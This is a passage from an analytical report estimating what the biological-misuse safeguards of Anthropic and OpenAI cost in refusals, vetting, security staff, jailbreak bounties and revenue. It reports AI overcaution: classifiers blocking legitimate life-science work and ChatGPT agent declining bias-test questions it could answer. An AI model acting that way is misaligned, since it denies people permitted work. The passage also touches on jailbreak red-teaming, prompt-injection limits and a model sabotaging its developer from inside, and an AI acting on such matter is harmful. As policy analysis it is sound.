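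This episode weakens the argument that error rates fall as classifiers improve. Error rates did fall for a given level of capability between February 2025 and January 2026, but when a more capable model arrived, Anthropic widened the block again, and biologists started out worse off than they had been with Opus 4.

### Exemptions and the work of deciding them

Anthropic's main answer to life scientists in May 2025 was to let them apply for an exemption. It vetted each applicant manually, then let customers with a real business need use Opus 4 without the real-time classifiers.

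Each exemption adds a small, permanent task after approval. Exempt accounts are valuable to attackers, who could pose as legitimate customers or steal a customer's API key, the secret code that identifies its requests. Anthropic therefore sets security requirements for exempt customers, monitors how they use the model, and pays outside firms to look for leaked keys on public forums and black markets.

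Anthropic hasn't published the number of applications, the share it approves or the time a decision takes. Reviewing them probably doesn't take much staff time. If the company received 500 applications a year and each took four hours, the work would fill about one full-time job. The burden on applicants is probably greater, since they have to prepare evidence and wait for an uncertain decision. A two-person start-up has to do this without the compliance department that a large drug company has.

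Anthropic also argued that exemptions make the classifiers safer, because legitimate researchers who have a proper way to get answers have less reason to look for jailbreaks, which leaves fewer for attackers to copy. This is plausible for researchers who can get an exemption, but exemptions give little help to students or independent researchers, who would find it harder to pass a check on organisational legitimacy.

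### OpenAI's account checks and API conditions

OpenAI used the same classification of biological requests to train its models and set up its monitors. Its models refuse all requests for help turning an organism into a weapon, which OpenAI considers to have almost no legitimate use. "High risk dual use" covers help that would meaningfully improve someone's ability to design, modify, grow or use an organism that can replicate itself. OpenAI withheld detailed, practical help in this category, although it recognised that the category includes work on vaccines and medicines. General explanations, classed as "low risk dual use", remain available.

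When ChatGPT agent refuses to give a vaccine researcher a laboratory protocol, it is following OpenAI's policy as written, so the refusal wouldn't appear in any false-positive rate. OpenAI's measured precision doesn't reflect such cases either, because it counts a flag on high-risk dual-use work as correct whatever the user's purpose.

With GPT-5, OpenAI also made some restrictions less visible. It trained the model to give the most helpful answer it safely could, whereas earlier models had tended to either answer fully or refuse. A biological question may now get a general overview without the practical steps. OpenAI found this approach substantially more helpful overall, and a partial answer is usually better than none. But it is also harder to measure how much the restrictions still affect legitimate users, because someone who receives a vague answer may never know that the model could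 have given a better one.

OpenAI can also ban users. Automated systems scan conversations with ChatGPT agent and GPT-5's reasoning models, and reviewers with expertise in biological threats help decide whether to ban someone. OpenAI tries to stop banned users from returning under other accounts, and in extreme cases it may notify the police. A mistaken ban harms a user far more than a mistaken refusal because it removes access for every purpose. OpenAI's public account of the safeguards gives no number of bans and no estimate of how many were mistaken.

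GPT-5 was the first model with High safeguards that OpenAI sold through its API, where one developer's account may carry requests from thousands of people whom OpenAI can't tell apart. To address this, the company added a field called `safety_identifier`, in which the developer can give each user a distinct label. If OpenAI sees repeated requests for harmful biological information, it recommends that the developer start using the field, and it may cut off access to the reasoning models if the developer declines.

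The field protects a developer from losing its access because of one user's behaviour. It also gives OpenAI ways to act on that one user:

- hold back the answer until a monitor has checked it;
- interrupt an answer while the model is writing it;
- reject all of that user's future requests.

Holding back the answer inconveniences users, who expect to see words appear immediately. OpenAI can also ask developers for identity or payment information, and may limit or refuse their access to the reasoning models if they don't provide it. OpenAI still screens the traffic of customers with a Zero Data Retention agreement for biological risk, even though it doesn't store the answers generated for them.

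All of these rules apply even to developers with no interest in biology, but they become burdensome only when someone's requests look suspicious, so the direct burden on most customers is probably close to zero. Companies that sell scientific tools to many users are the most exposed, because their ordinary traffic resembles what OpenAI is looking for.

Anthropic also closes accounts. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which relies on reporting by The New York Times, covers several users whom Anthropic blocked because their activity looked suspiciously close to weapons research. The company did not know whether they meant any harm. Outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguard worked as planned or legitimate scientists lost their access.

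### Limits on ChatGPT agent that had other causes

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with many restrictions. Most of those an ordinary user would notice were meant to guard against prompt injection, expensive mistakes and harmful tasks, and were unrelated to the High designation.

| Limit | Main reason | Due to the High tier? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's memory switched off | prompt injection | no |
| Command-line tool can fetch only images and certain datasets | prompt injection | no |
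| Agent pauses in email or bank accounts if the user stops watching | prompt injection and mistakes | no |
| Agent asks before buying something or sending an email | prompt injection and mistakes | no |
| Agent refuses to transfer money between accounts | harm from high-stakes financial actions | no |
| No detailed help with high-risk dual-use biology | biological weapons | mostly |
| Biological screening of all traffic | biological weapons | mostly |
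| Bans for users seeking to create a biological threat | biological weapons | mostly |

The last three rows are marked "mostly" because OpenAI already had some biological safeguards on o3 before it applied the higher tier. Attributing every limit in the table to the High tier would greatly overstate its effect on users. A person booking a holiday with the agent would have run into several of the first five limits but none of the biological ones.

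Some refusals came from general over-caution. On a test of social bias, the agent lost marks mainly because it declined questions it had enough information to answer within OpenAI's rules. Tests that count all refusals together, as Google's comparison for Deep Think did, would include errors like these.

### Trusted access from 2025 to 2026

OpenAI planned a less restricted version of its models for vetted customers in fields such as biodefence and the life sciences. Approved users would get detailed answers on dual-use topics but still no help with weapons. The company was still building this programme when it launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Anthropic had exemptions available when it launched Opus 4, so in the first weeks of each activation a legitimate virologist could seek an exemption from the safeguards at Anthropic but apparently not at OpenAI.

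During 2026, Anthropic expanded its individual exemptions into a larger system. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to Opus, Sonnet and the more powerful Mythos models, with more permissive safeguards for biological work. The most capable models have stricter conditions. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding support for scientists* that it was working with the US government on an access programme for life-science professionals who wanted to use Mythos-class models, and had begun enrolling participants.

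That announcement was mainly an offer to academic researchers. Anthropic invited principal investigators, the scientists who run laboratories, to verify themselves and add their teams to a plan, and said that any researcher could apply for up to $50,000 of credits per project. Physicists who joined could use Fable, the better model, but Anthropic limited biologists and chemists to Opus-class models for the time being because Fable would continue to block professional biology and drug development.

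By late 2026, access to Anthropic's best biological capabilities depended heavily on who the user was. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model for cybersecurity and life-science research available only to organisations the company has vetted. Verification suits an established laboratory better than a classifier that wrongly blocks one question in six. A researcher who can't pass verification gets little from this improvement and has to rely on Anthropic continuing to narrow the classifiers on the models that everyone can use.

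## Security controls, staff and testing

Besides the classifiers and vetting, ASL-3 includes a standard for protecting the model weights from theft. Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls to meet it. Customers rarely notice them, but the controls change how Anthropic's staff install software, edit code and move data.

Anthropic hasn't published the cost of this work. It has published the share of its employees who work on security, which works out to roughly 70 people, and its jailbreak rewards, which go up to $26,000. An inside account from 2026 also describes demands on staff attention, which wouldn't appear in any budget.

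### What four of the controls cost in daily work

Anthropic described four of the new measures in detail but discussed the burden on staff for only one, code review. In the repositories that hold model weights and security systems, some changes now need extra reviews, every change must carry a cryptographic signature, and designated teams own the most sensitive files. An engineer may have to wait for someone on another team before making a small fix that used to take minutes. To limit delays, Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes, such as minor updates to work that a colleague has already approved. It says the new rules improve security "without significantly reducing engineering velocity".

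This is plausible because the stricter rules apply only to certain repositories. But Anthropic gave no measurement, such as the average time to approve a change before and after the rules took effect. The claim also covers only the code-review measures, so it is little evidence of how burdensome the other controls are.

Approved-software lists probably cause more everyday annoyance. Staff devices run only programs that Anthropic has approved, which blocks simpler malware. In its October 2024 plans, Anthropic expected to have a strict approval process for anything staff need to install. An engineer who wants to try a new debugging tool has to ask and wait, though a recruiter who works in a browser would hardly notice. If 500 engineers each lost 15 minutes a week this way, for example, the company would lose 125 hours a week, or about three full-time jobs.

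Two-person approval takes time from both the employee who requests access to the weights and the colleague who approves it. If there were fifty requests a day, each taking one person ten minutes and the other five, they would use 12.5 hours of staff time a day. An engineer fixing an urgent fault at night also has to find a colleague who is awake. However, Anthropic had written about this control in July 2023 and referred to its "continued use" in May 2025, so only part of the burden came with ASL-3. Anthropic's 2024 plans included research tools that don't need direct access to the weights, which would reduce the number of requests.

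Limits on outgoing data are the most unusual of the four, and Anthropic described them as experimental. Model weights are very large files, so a slow connection gives the company time to notice a theft. If the weights take up one terabyte, a thief could copy them in about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, but would need more than nine days at 10 megabits a second.

The limits can also slow everything else that leaves the same systems, such as logs, research data and legitimate copies of a model, so staff have to trace normal data flows before they can tighten the limits much. In May 2025 the limits were still "preliminary", and Anthropic expected to need time to make them low enough to stop a thief who had already broken in. It had done the early work without yet getting the main benefit, and much of the disruption to staff was probably still to come.

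Other companies bear some of the cost of the 100 controls, because partners that host Claude must have equivalent protections, including code review by several people and simulated attacks. Anthropic would also have needed to do some of this work to sell to large companies, even if its models had no biological capabilities. Many of the controls are common practice at security-conscious companies, and business customers often ask for certifications such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which Anthropic holds.

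Anthropic also wasn't enforcing every control everywhere at launch in May 2025. Its list of next steps included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". These exceptions weakened protection but spared people some inconvenience, so the daily burden was lighter than it would have been under full enforcement.

### How many people worked on security

Under its policy, Anthropic expected 5–10% of its employees to work on security. At activation, it counted 5.2% in "security and security-adjacent roles" and considered the commitment fulfilled. It didn't say how many people that was, and outside estimates of its total staff differ widely.

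Contrary Research, which profiles private technology companies, puts Anthropic's headcount at about 950 in November 2024, a figure from Amodei, and 1,097 in 2025. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* (2026) estimates 4,747 in June 2026 after a year of rapid growth, which implies about 1,930 in June 2025. Pasricha's *Anthropic* (2025), an organisation chart published by The Information, reported more than 2,000 in November 2025.

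| Source | Date | Employees | 5.2% of employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrary Research | November 2024 | about 950 | 49 |
| Contrary Research | 2025 | 1,097 | 57 |
| Revelio Labs | June 2025 | about 1,930 | 100 |
| Pasricha | November 2025 | more than 2,000 | more than 104 |

Revelio Labs probably overstates the 2025 number. It counts 617 Anthropic employees in 2023, while Pasricha puts the total at roughly 300 in December 2023. If Anthropic grew at a steady rate from 950 people in November 2024 to just over 2,000 a year later, it had about 1,400 in May 2025, and 5.2% of that is about 73 people.

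The bottom of the range, 5%, would have been 70 people, and the top about 140. Anthropic therefore exceeded its own minimum by about three people. It didn't define "security-adjacent", so the classification of a few jobs could have determined whether it met that minimum.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports that Anthropic's personnel expenses were $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026. Using Revelio Labs' June headcount, that is at least $1.3 million per employee per year. The average was probably lower in 2025, when Anthropic's shares were worth less. If each person cost $500,000 to $1.3 million a year, 73 people would cost about $37 million to $95 million a year.

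Anthropic would have spent most of that money on security even without ASL-3, but it hasn't published the share of its staff who worked on security before it began preparing. If the preparation raised that share by one percentage point, ASL-3 added about 14 people, at a cost of $7 million to $18 million a year. A requirement set as a percentage of staff also grows with the company. At the 5,300 employees Anthropic reported for September 2026, 5.2% would be about 276 people.

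### Rewards for breaking the classifiers

As part of its testing, Anthropic set rewards of $1,500 to $26,000 for outsiders who find jailbreaks, with more for those that work on more questions and produce better answers. It calculated that a skilled tester who needs about 50 hours to find a high-quality universal jailbreak would earn $520 an hour.

The 50-hour figure is based on the four people who answered all eight questions in the public contest of February 2025, so the hourly rate applies only to people who succeed. The fastest needed about 33 hours, which would make the top reward worth almost $800 an hour. Most people would earn nothing. If everyone who got past the first question had been competing for $26,000 awards, and the same four had won, the average entrant would have received about $300.

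The contest itself paid less. Four teams shared $55,000, or about $275 an hour if they were the same four winners and each spent 50 hours.

These odds make a bounty cheap for the company. In the first programme, which Sharma and colleagues ran on a prototype, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. At $520 an hour, that much testing would have cost about $1.6 million, but under a bounty the testers bear most of the cost of failed attempts.

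Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced the pre-launch round. Participants found few effective jailbreaks, so total payments were probably modest. Even one top reward every week would cost about $1.4 million a year, far below the estimated security payroll.

Responding to a jailbreak report probably costs more than the reward for finding the jailbreak. Staff have to check the report, repair the classifier and make sure the repair doesn't block too many harmless requests. Anthropic can often make a simple repair in one to ten days, but a jailbreak that exposes a basic weakness might require weeks or months of work on a new defence. Anthropic hasn't published what it pays the firms that watch for jailbreaks and leaked keys.

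### Excluding insiders from the security standard

The amendment of May 14, 2025, eight days before the release of Opus 4, reduced the number of people Anthropic's security had to stop. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, Anthropic's term for those who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. The term is misleading because it includes ordinary engineers with the right permissions, however little they know about stealing files.

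Anthropic announced the amendment on its page of policy updates, calling it "a minor revision". It argued that the main biological danger comes from many people having an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause this than theft of the weights. The few employees capable of stealing them would therefore add little to the risk. The security standard also applies to models that could automate the work of a junior AI researcher. For those, Anthropic said the main danger was a model sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't usually require stolen weights.

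The day after the launch, an outside critic objected that Anthropic hadn't said how many employees the exclusion covered or what counted as a system that processes weights. If that meant any work on the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface, the exclusion might cover a large share of the technical staff. The critic also pointed out that criminal groups, which the standard still covers, often break in by taking over an employee's account. A company that can't stop its own engineers may not be able to stop someone logged in as one of them.

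Two-person approval partly answers the second objection, since a hacker with one stolen account still needs a colleague to approve the request. Anthropic's argument about numbers is weaker, because a thief who published the weights would immediately give many people a model without safeguards, and nobody could take it back. The argument holds only if theft is much less likely than a lasting jailbreak, or if thieves keep the weights to themselves. The critic expected theft to become more attractive as models grow more valuable.

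The timing also raised the suspicion that Anthropic couldn't meet the earlier version. The critic acknowledged possible innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that were too expensive to keep, or a late security assessment that found problems Anthropic then contained. Obsolete, writing about a different policy change that week, argued that Anthropic should flag more clearly any change important enough to involve the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic disclosed the insider amendment but called it minor, which gave readers little reason to look closely.

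An Anthropic employee who advised the Responsible Scaling Officer at the time has since described confusion among staff about which insiders the security controls had to stop. Some believed that even technical employees with authorised access to the weights shouldn't be able to steal them, which the adviser considered unrealistic in the time available. Others aimed to stop only less capable insiders, and the adviser thinks Anthropic probably met that goal even without the limits on outgoing data.

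On this evidence, the amendment probably saved Anthropic a lot of work if the stricter reading was correct, and very little otherwise. The old text's much narrower exclusion supports the stricter reading. Protecting the weights from engineers who work with them might mean having a randomly chosen colleague inspect every command, or cutting the relevant offices and data centres off from the internet. Either would slow research far more than the controls Anthropic adopted. Missing the security standard would also have cost Anthropic more than missing the one for classifiers, because a security failure could stop the training of new models. Removing that risk could easily have been worth more than the annual cost of the whole security staff.

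### Attention and priorities

The same adviser, who later led the rewriting of the policy, published a personal account in February 2026. It describes costs that salaries and bounties don't capture. To make the classifiers work, staff had to:

- build them into Anthropic's products and update both as they changed;
- keep them cheap and fast;
- respond to customers whose requests they wrongly blocked;
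- decide who should get an exemption;
- persuade partner companies to run the same filters.

People in different departments did this work. They had different managers, other urgent priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. The Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with many of them. Researchers also prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy pressured them to, which presumably left less time for other research.

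The adviser, whose job was to help carry out the RSP, believes Anthropic would not have made its models this hard to jailbreak without a policy like it, but is "pretty uncertain" whether the result justified the effort. The uncertainty is about the choice of target, since a company could instead have made its models somewhat harder to misuse on a wider range of subjects.

The safeguards report that Anthropic published at launch also took effort to write, since staff had to gather information from many parts of the company. The adviser found this useful because it showed where the defences were weakest. Since then, when staff have proposed changing a classifier or granting an exemption, colleagues have often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next update. The need to explain such decisions slows some of them, and is part of the reason for having the report.

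The adviser thinks the policy led Anthropic to build up its security capacity more aggressively. But the company concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on outgoing data. The adviser considers those limits a reasonable bet, but worries that they drew effort away from many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected Anthropic against a wider range of attacks. If so, ASL-3 may have left other things, such as customer data or internal systems, less secure than if Anthropic had spent the same effort differently.

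The adviser had spent about a year pushing to replace the old policy, so they had a reason to stress its drawbacks. But they also credit the policy with real achievements and accept some responsibility for the emphasis on weights, which makes their criticism more believable. Their account shows that the policy took considerable attention, but it includes no hours or budgets to measure how much.

### OpenAI's security claims

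OpenAI has published much less about what High security involved. Treating ChatGPT agent as High should have triggered the required security controls as well as the safeguards against misuse. The system card describes the product's biological monitors at length but has about one paragraph on security. It mentions "safeguards consistent with High capability models" without making clear whether these include the security controls.

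A critic who reviewed the card thought OpenAI probably believed it was meeting its own security standard, but couldn't find a plain statement that it was. The critic also argued that the standard is so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove such a claim. Anthropic's "more than 100" controls are also hard to check because it described only some of them, but it did name specific measures and admit that some had exceptions.

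OpenAI did not say how many controls it added or what share of its staff worked on security, so its spending cannot be estimated the way Anthropic's was. It may have spent just as much, or it may already have had most of the controls in place, in which case the High designation would have added little to its security costs.

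## Effects on revenue and profit margin

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published accounts show a loss from activating the higher safeguard tier. Anthropic's sales grew about twelvefold in 2025, the year it activated ASL-3, and growth that fast could easily hide a loss. OpenAI's only annual total combines the months before and after it activated its higher tier in July. Estimates based on Anthropic's own cost figures put the loss in the first full year at $30 million to $1 billion, most likely around $150 million, or less than 1% of sales.

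### Revenue before and after activation

Most of the Anthropic figures come from its S-1, the registration statement a company files in the US before first selling shares to the public. Anthropic published it on October 26, 2026 and has since amended it. According to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026), Anthropic's annual sales rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. The half-year totals below are from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Three of the quarterly figures are from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), and the other two were calculated by subtraction.

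| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | $1.16 billion | not available |
| July–September 2025 | $1.38 billion | not available |
| October–December 2025 | about $2.0 billion | 48% |
| January–March 2026 | $4.73 billion | 131% |
| April–June 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% |
| July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% |

Opus 4 came out on May 22, 2025, so only 40 days of the first row fall after activation. Annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue scaled to a full year) was about $1 billion at the end of 2024 and $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to inter.capital's *meet the father of claude*.

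The writer Ed Zitron made OpenAI's 2025 accounts public, and the Financial Times verified them. OpenAI took in $13.07 billion and spent $34 billion, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. Annual figures can't show whether sales changed after OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July.

### Why fast growth doesn't settle the question

Measuring any revenue Anthropic lost to the safeguards would require knowing what it would have earned without them, but many other things raised its sales in the same months. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 without the safeguards on the same day as Opus 4, and businesses were spending much more on AI for coding.

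Anthropic's revenue also grew fast enough to hide a large loss of sales. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, it grew by about 1% a day, so permanently losing 1% of sales would have set revenue back by only one day. In late 2025 it grew by roughly 0.4% a day, so even a 5% loss would have set it back by only about 12 days.

A slowdown in revenue growth doesn't prove that safeguards reduced revenue either. Growth fell to 47% in the third quarter of 2026, and for part of that quarter Anthropic was still diverting almost all biology questions from Fable 5 to a weaker model. But Mowshowitz (2026) gave other explanations for the slowdown in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*: customers disliked several Opus releases, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, Fable had data retention problems, and some people thought that demand dips in the summer.

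Anthropic could look for lost revenue in its own records. If the classifiers drove biologists away from Opus 4, life-science customers should have shifted their spending towards Sonnet 4 more than other customers did. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic doesn't appear to have published sales by model or by industry.

### What Anthropic spends to serve customers

The computing cost of screening depends on how much Anthropic spends on inference. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that the company's cost of revenue for serving customers was $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, up 135% from a year earlier, which implies about $1.02 billion in the first half of 2025. Inference fell from about 88% of revenue to 15% over the same period. The 15% share matches the margin in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin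 Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

The second half of 2025 was the first full half-year under ASL-3, and its inference cost has to be estimated. *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025. EconoTimes' figure for the first half is $2.33 billion, which leaves $5.0 billion for the second. Inference was about 44% of this spending in the first half of 2025 and 27% in the first half of 2026. If its share in the second half of 2025 was between those figures, inference cost $1.3 billion to $2.2 billion, or 39–64% of the half-year's revenue.

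Kahn also put computing for research at $9.7 billion in the first half of 2026, more than the $8.95 billion that Anthropic reported for all computing and infrastructure. His figure may include other research expenses. The estimates below don't use it.

### Lost margin

The first loss is the cost of running the classifiers:

lost margin = compute overhead × inference cost

If inference costs half of revenue, a 5% overhead for classifiers takes about 2.5% of revenue. Anthropic's reported costs presumably already include its classifiers, so the relevant figure is the classifiers' share of the total. A 30% overhead, the top of the range for Opus 4 at launch, is 23% of the total, because screening accounts for $30 of every $130 spent. At 5%, the overhead and the share are nearly the same.

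| Period | Inference as a share of revenue | Revenue lost if screening is 5% of inference | Revenue lost if screening is 23% of inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 88% | 4.4% | 20% |
| July–December 2025 | 39–64% | 2.0–3.2% | 9–15% |
| January–June 2026 | 15% | 0.7% | 3.4% |

The table assumes that every request runs on a guarded model. The first row mostly covers the period before ASL-3, so it shows roughly what the tier would have cost on all of Anthropic's traffic at that time. Between the first row and the last, the cost of the same classifiers fell to about a sixth of its earlier share of revenue, because each dollar Anthropic spent on inference brought in far more revenue.

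A dollar estimate for July 2025 to June 2026 also requires the share of inference that ran on guarded models, which Anthropic hasn't published. That share was probably small in the summer of 2025, when only Opus models had the protections, and larger after Sonnet 4.5 came out in September.

- In the low case, a third of inference ran on guarded models. Screening took 5% of the cost in 2025 and 1% in 2026, and the bill was about $30 million.
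- In the middle case, half of inference ran on guarded models and screening took 5% throughout, the share that Amodei gave for some models. The bill was about $100 million.
- In the high case, all inference ran on guarded models. Screening took 23% in 2025 and 5% in 2026, and the bill was about $630 million.

These figures are based on what Anthropic paid for its chips, not on the sales the chips could have supported. In the first half of 2026, each dollar of inference cost supported $6.80 of revenue. At that ratio, the $120 million of computing in the high case could in principle have produced about $800 million of sales.

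Computing was scarce. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Anthropic had at times wanted more computing than cloud providers would supply. According to Rijo, Anthropic used $5.0 billion of short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026 and told investors that such capacity costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. But inference was only about 27% of its computing and infrastructure spending earlier that year. A company short of chips for customers could have taken some from research or rented more at the higher price. The cost was therefore probably closer to the price of replacement chips than to $800 million.

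### Lost sales from a delay

The second loss comes from selling the model later:

lost sales = days of delay ÷ 365 × the yearly sales the new model adds

A 14-day delay to a model that adds $600 million a year in sales costs about $23 million in revenue. This estimate uses the model's eventual sales rate, even though few customers buy on the first day, because a delay postpones the whole build-up of sales.

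Anthropic hasn't said how much revenue Opus 4 added. Its annualized revenue rose by $3.2 billion, from $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025 to $5.5 billion in the third quarter. Sonnet 4 and new customers contributed to that rise, so $3.2 billion is a generous upper limit for Opus 4. A fifth of that is roughly the $600 million in the example.

The delay was probably between 0 and 21 days, so the loss ranges from zero to about $185 million, based on $3.2 billion a year. The loss would be much larger if a late Opus 4 had also delayed every later model. Revenue ran at about $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, so a 14-day shift in the company's whole growth would have cost about $2.5 billion by then. Nothing public suggests that every later model slipped by two weeks.

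### Lost customers

The third loss comes from users who leave because of refusals or restrictions:

lost sales = the affected segment's sales × the share who leave

Anthropic earned about $19.7 billion between July 2025 and June 2026. We can only guess what share of that came from life-science customers and how much of their spending Anthropic lost because of the safeguards. If these customers provided 1% of revenue and Anthropic lost 1% of their spending, the loss was about $2 million. If they provided 5% and Anthropic lost a fifth of their spending, the loss was about $200 million. A middle guess of 2% and 5% gives about $20 million.

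Kahn reported that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their usage or cancel with little or no notice, and that about 80% of its revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use. A frustrated laboratory could therefore move half its work to a rival without closing its account. It could also stay with Anthropic but switch to Sonnet 4, which cost a fifth as much per token as Opus 4, reducing Anthropic's revenue from that work by 80%.

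The customer figures don't reveal any departures. Net revenue retention compares what the same customers spend now with what they spent a year earlier, normally counting those who left as spending nothing. Anthropic's was about 900% in September 2026, according to Rijo. Losing customers who had provided 2% of the earlier spending would have lowered the figure to that level from about 918%, assuming their spending would otherwise have grown like the rest, and nobody outside the company could notice that difference.

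Anthropic's sales were also concentrated. Dina relayed that two unnamed customers provided nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue, or more than $500 million each on average. Losing either one would have cost more than the high estimate for all life-science customers. But there is no evidence that either works in biology, and the classifiers would rarely have affected a customer in another field.

### The total, and the input that matters most

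| Loss, July 2025 to June 2026 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | $30 million | $100 million | $630 million |
| Delay to Opus 4 | 0 | $23 million | $185 million |
| Lost customers | $2 million | $20 million | $200 million |
| Total | about $30 million | about $145 million | about $1 billion |
| Share of $19.7 billion revenue | 0.2% | 0.7% | 5% |

The table counts the delay as part of the first year, although it occurred in the weeks before. The table also leaves out security staff. The high case combines the worst value of every input, which is unlikely to have happened.

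The compute overhead in the second half of 2025 has the largest effect on the estimate. Lowering it from 23% to 5% in the high case removes about $400 million, more than eliminating either the delay or the lost customers. Halving the share of inference that runs on guarded models has the next largest effect, removing about $315 million. Anthropic knows both numbers and could publish them without revealing how its classifiers work.

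Even the high case, an extra $145 million, is small beside Anthropic's 2025 operating loss, which Dina relayed as $8.06 billion. Investors were financing losses of that size to gain customers and train new models, so the extra cost probably didn't threaten the business.

OpenAI's loss from biological screening is harder to estimate because its accounts don't list that cost separately. About $17 billion, close to half of its $34 billion in costs, went to Microsoft, which mainly supplies it with computing. If screening had taken 1% of those payments from July 17 to the end of the year, it would have cost about $80 million, or 0.6% of OpenAI's revenue for the year. The 1% should probably apply to a smaller amount, because the payments also covered work other than serving users.

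### What Anthropic told investors

The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, warns investors in general terms that profit may not come first. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. This duty would allow directors to accept a costly safeguard but doesn't require them to accept any particular loss.

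Anthropic's more specific disclosures concern later tiers. In its November 2 amendment, it warned investors that it might "imminently" meet its Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", as Rijo reported. Meeting that threshold would bring new requirements under the policy. On November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold.

Safety testing can also create a legal cost that the estimates above don't include. Franzen reported that some of Anthropic's agreements with outside model evaluators expose it to uncapped liability for certain third-party claims. That liability may never cost anything, but a single large claim could exceed the annual bill for classifiers.

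Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" in the filing. Anthropic had a reason to do this, because investors want to hear about growth, while readers of its safety policy want to hear that it will give up some growth. Anyone who reads only the filing might therefore underestimate what Anthropic would spend on safeguards, or overestimate it after reading only the safety policy.

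### Gains to set against the costs

The clearest gain from activation was that Anthropic could release Opus 4 without first settling whether the model crossed the threshold, which would have taken at least nine months. At the $600 million a year in the earlier example, a 270-day delay would have cost about $440 million, three times the middle estimate for the safeguards. Activating ASL-3 was therefore more profitable than delaying the release, but not more profitable than having no safety policy at all.

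Trust among business customers could be worth more, but it is harder to measure. The number of customers worth more than $100,000 a year to Anthropic rose from 950 to 11,900 in the year to September 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Most of them presumably came for the quality of the models. Anthropic would need only about 1% more sales to recover the middle estimate of the cost, so a few large banks that preferred a cautious supplier would have been enough. The accounts would not show that the banks bought for this reason, just as they do not show the loss of biologists as customers.

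A reputation for caution can also drive customers away. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, described Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which began when the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute might lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. The refusal was unrelated to ASL-3, but customers may not separate the two when deciding whether Anthropic is a reliable supplier.

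Safeguards also make a disaster less likely. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, so shareholders would bear much of the loss. Tully reported that investors expected the company to be worth $1.8 trillion to $2.0 trillion when it went public. If a biological attack traced to Claude would destroy that value, safeguards costing $145 million a year would pay for themselves by cutting the yearly chance of such an attack by about 1 in 12,000. At $1 billion a year, they would have to cut it by about 1 in 1,800. Anthropic was worth far less in May 2025, so the safeguards had to reduce the risk by more then to justify their cost. This calculation leaves out the harm to victims, which is the main reason for the safeguards.

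A company that warns that its model might help someone build a weapon is also advertising how capable the model is. Anthropic could have published that warning without paying to run classifiers on every request to Opus 4, which is evidence against the cynical view that the activation was purely marketing. But if the classifiers cost less than 1% of revenue, they may also have been a cheap way to make the warning believable.

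The S-1 gives mixed support to the cynical view that Anthropic's talk of danger is marketing. Nolan counted about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300 pages, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But companies list risks partly to protect themselves against shareholder lawsuits, so the length of the list is weak evidence of their motives. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated most alignment problems as ordinary ones. This is harder to reconcile with marketing, because if Anthropic thought that talk of danger sold shares, it would probably have put more of it in the filing.

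## What the decisions show about willingness to bear larger costs

Activating ASL-3 probably cost Anthropic less than 1% of its revenue in the first year, and OpenAI's biological screening may have cost it a similar share. Both companies paid this without proof of danger, but that is weak evidence that they would accept a much larger cost, such as stopping training for several months, if the danger became clear. If a pause had set Anthropic's growth back by one quarter in 2026, its revenue from July to September would have been about $11.6 billion instead of $17.0 billion. That loss of $5.4 billion is about 37 times the middle estimate of what ASL-3 cost for a whole year.

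### What a cheap decision can reveal

If careful and careless companies would both have switched on the classifiers, outsiders can't tell which kind a company is from its decision to do so.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an outsider sorts AI companies into three types: those that would give up nothing for safety, those that would give up a small amount and those that would give up a large amount. Before seeing any decision, the outsider gives a company a 30% chance of being the first type, 40% the second and 30% the third. The outsider also guesses that the first type had a 20% chance of activating a higher tier in 2025, since it might do so for publicity, while the second had a 90% chance and the third 95%.

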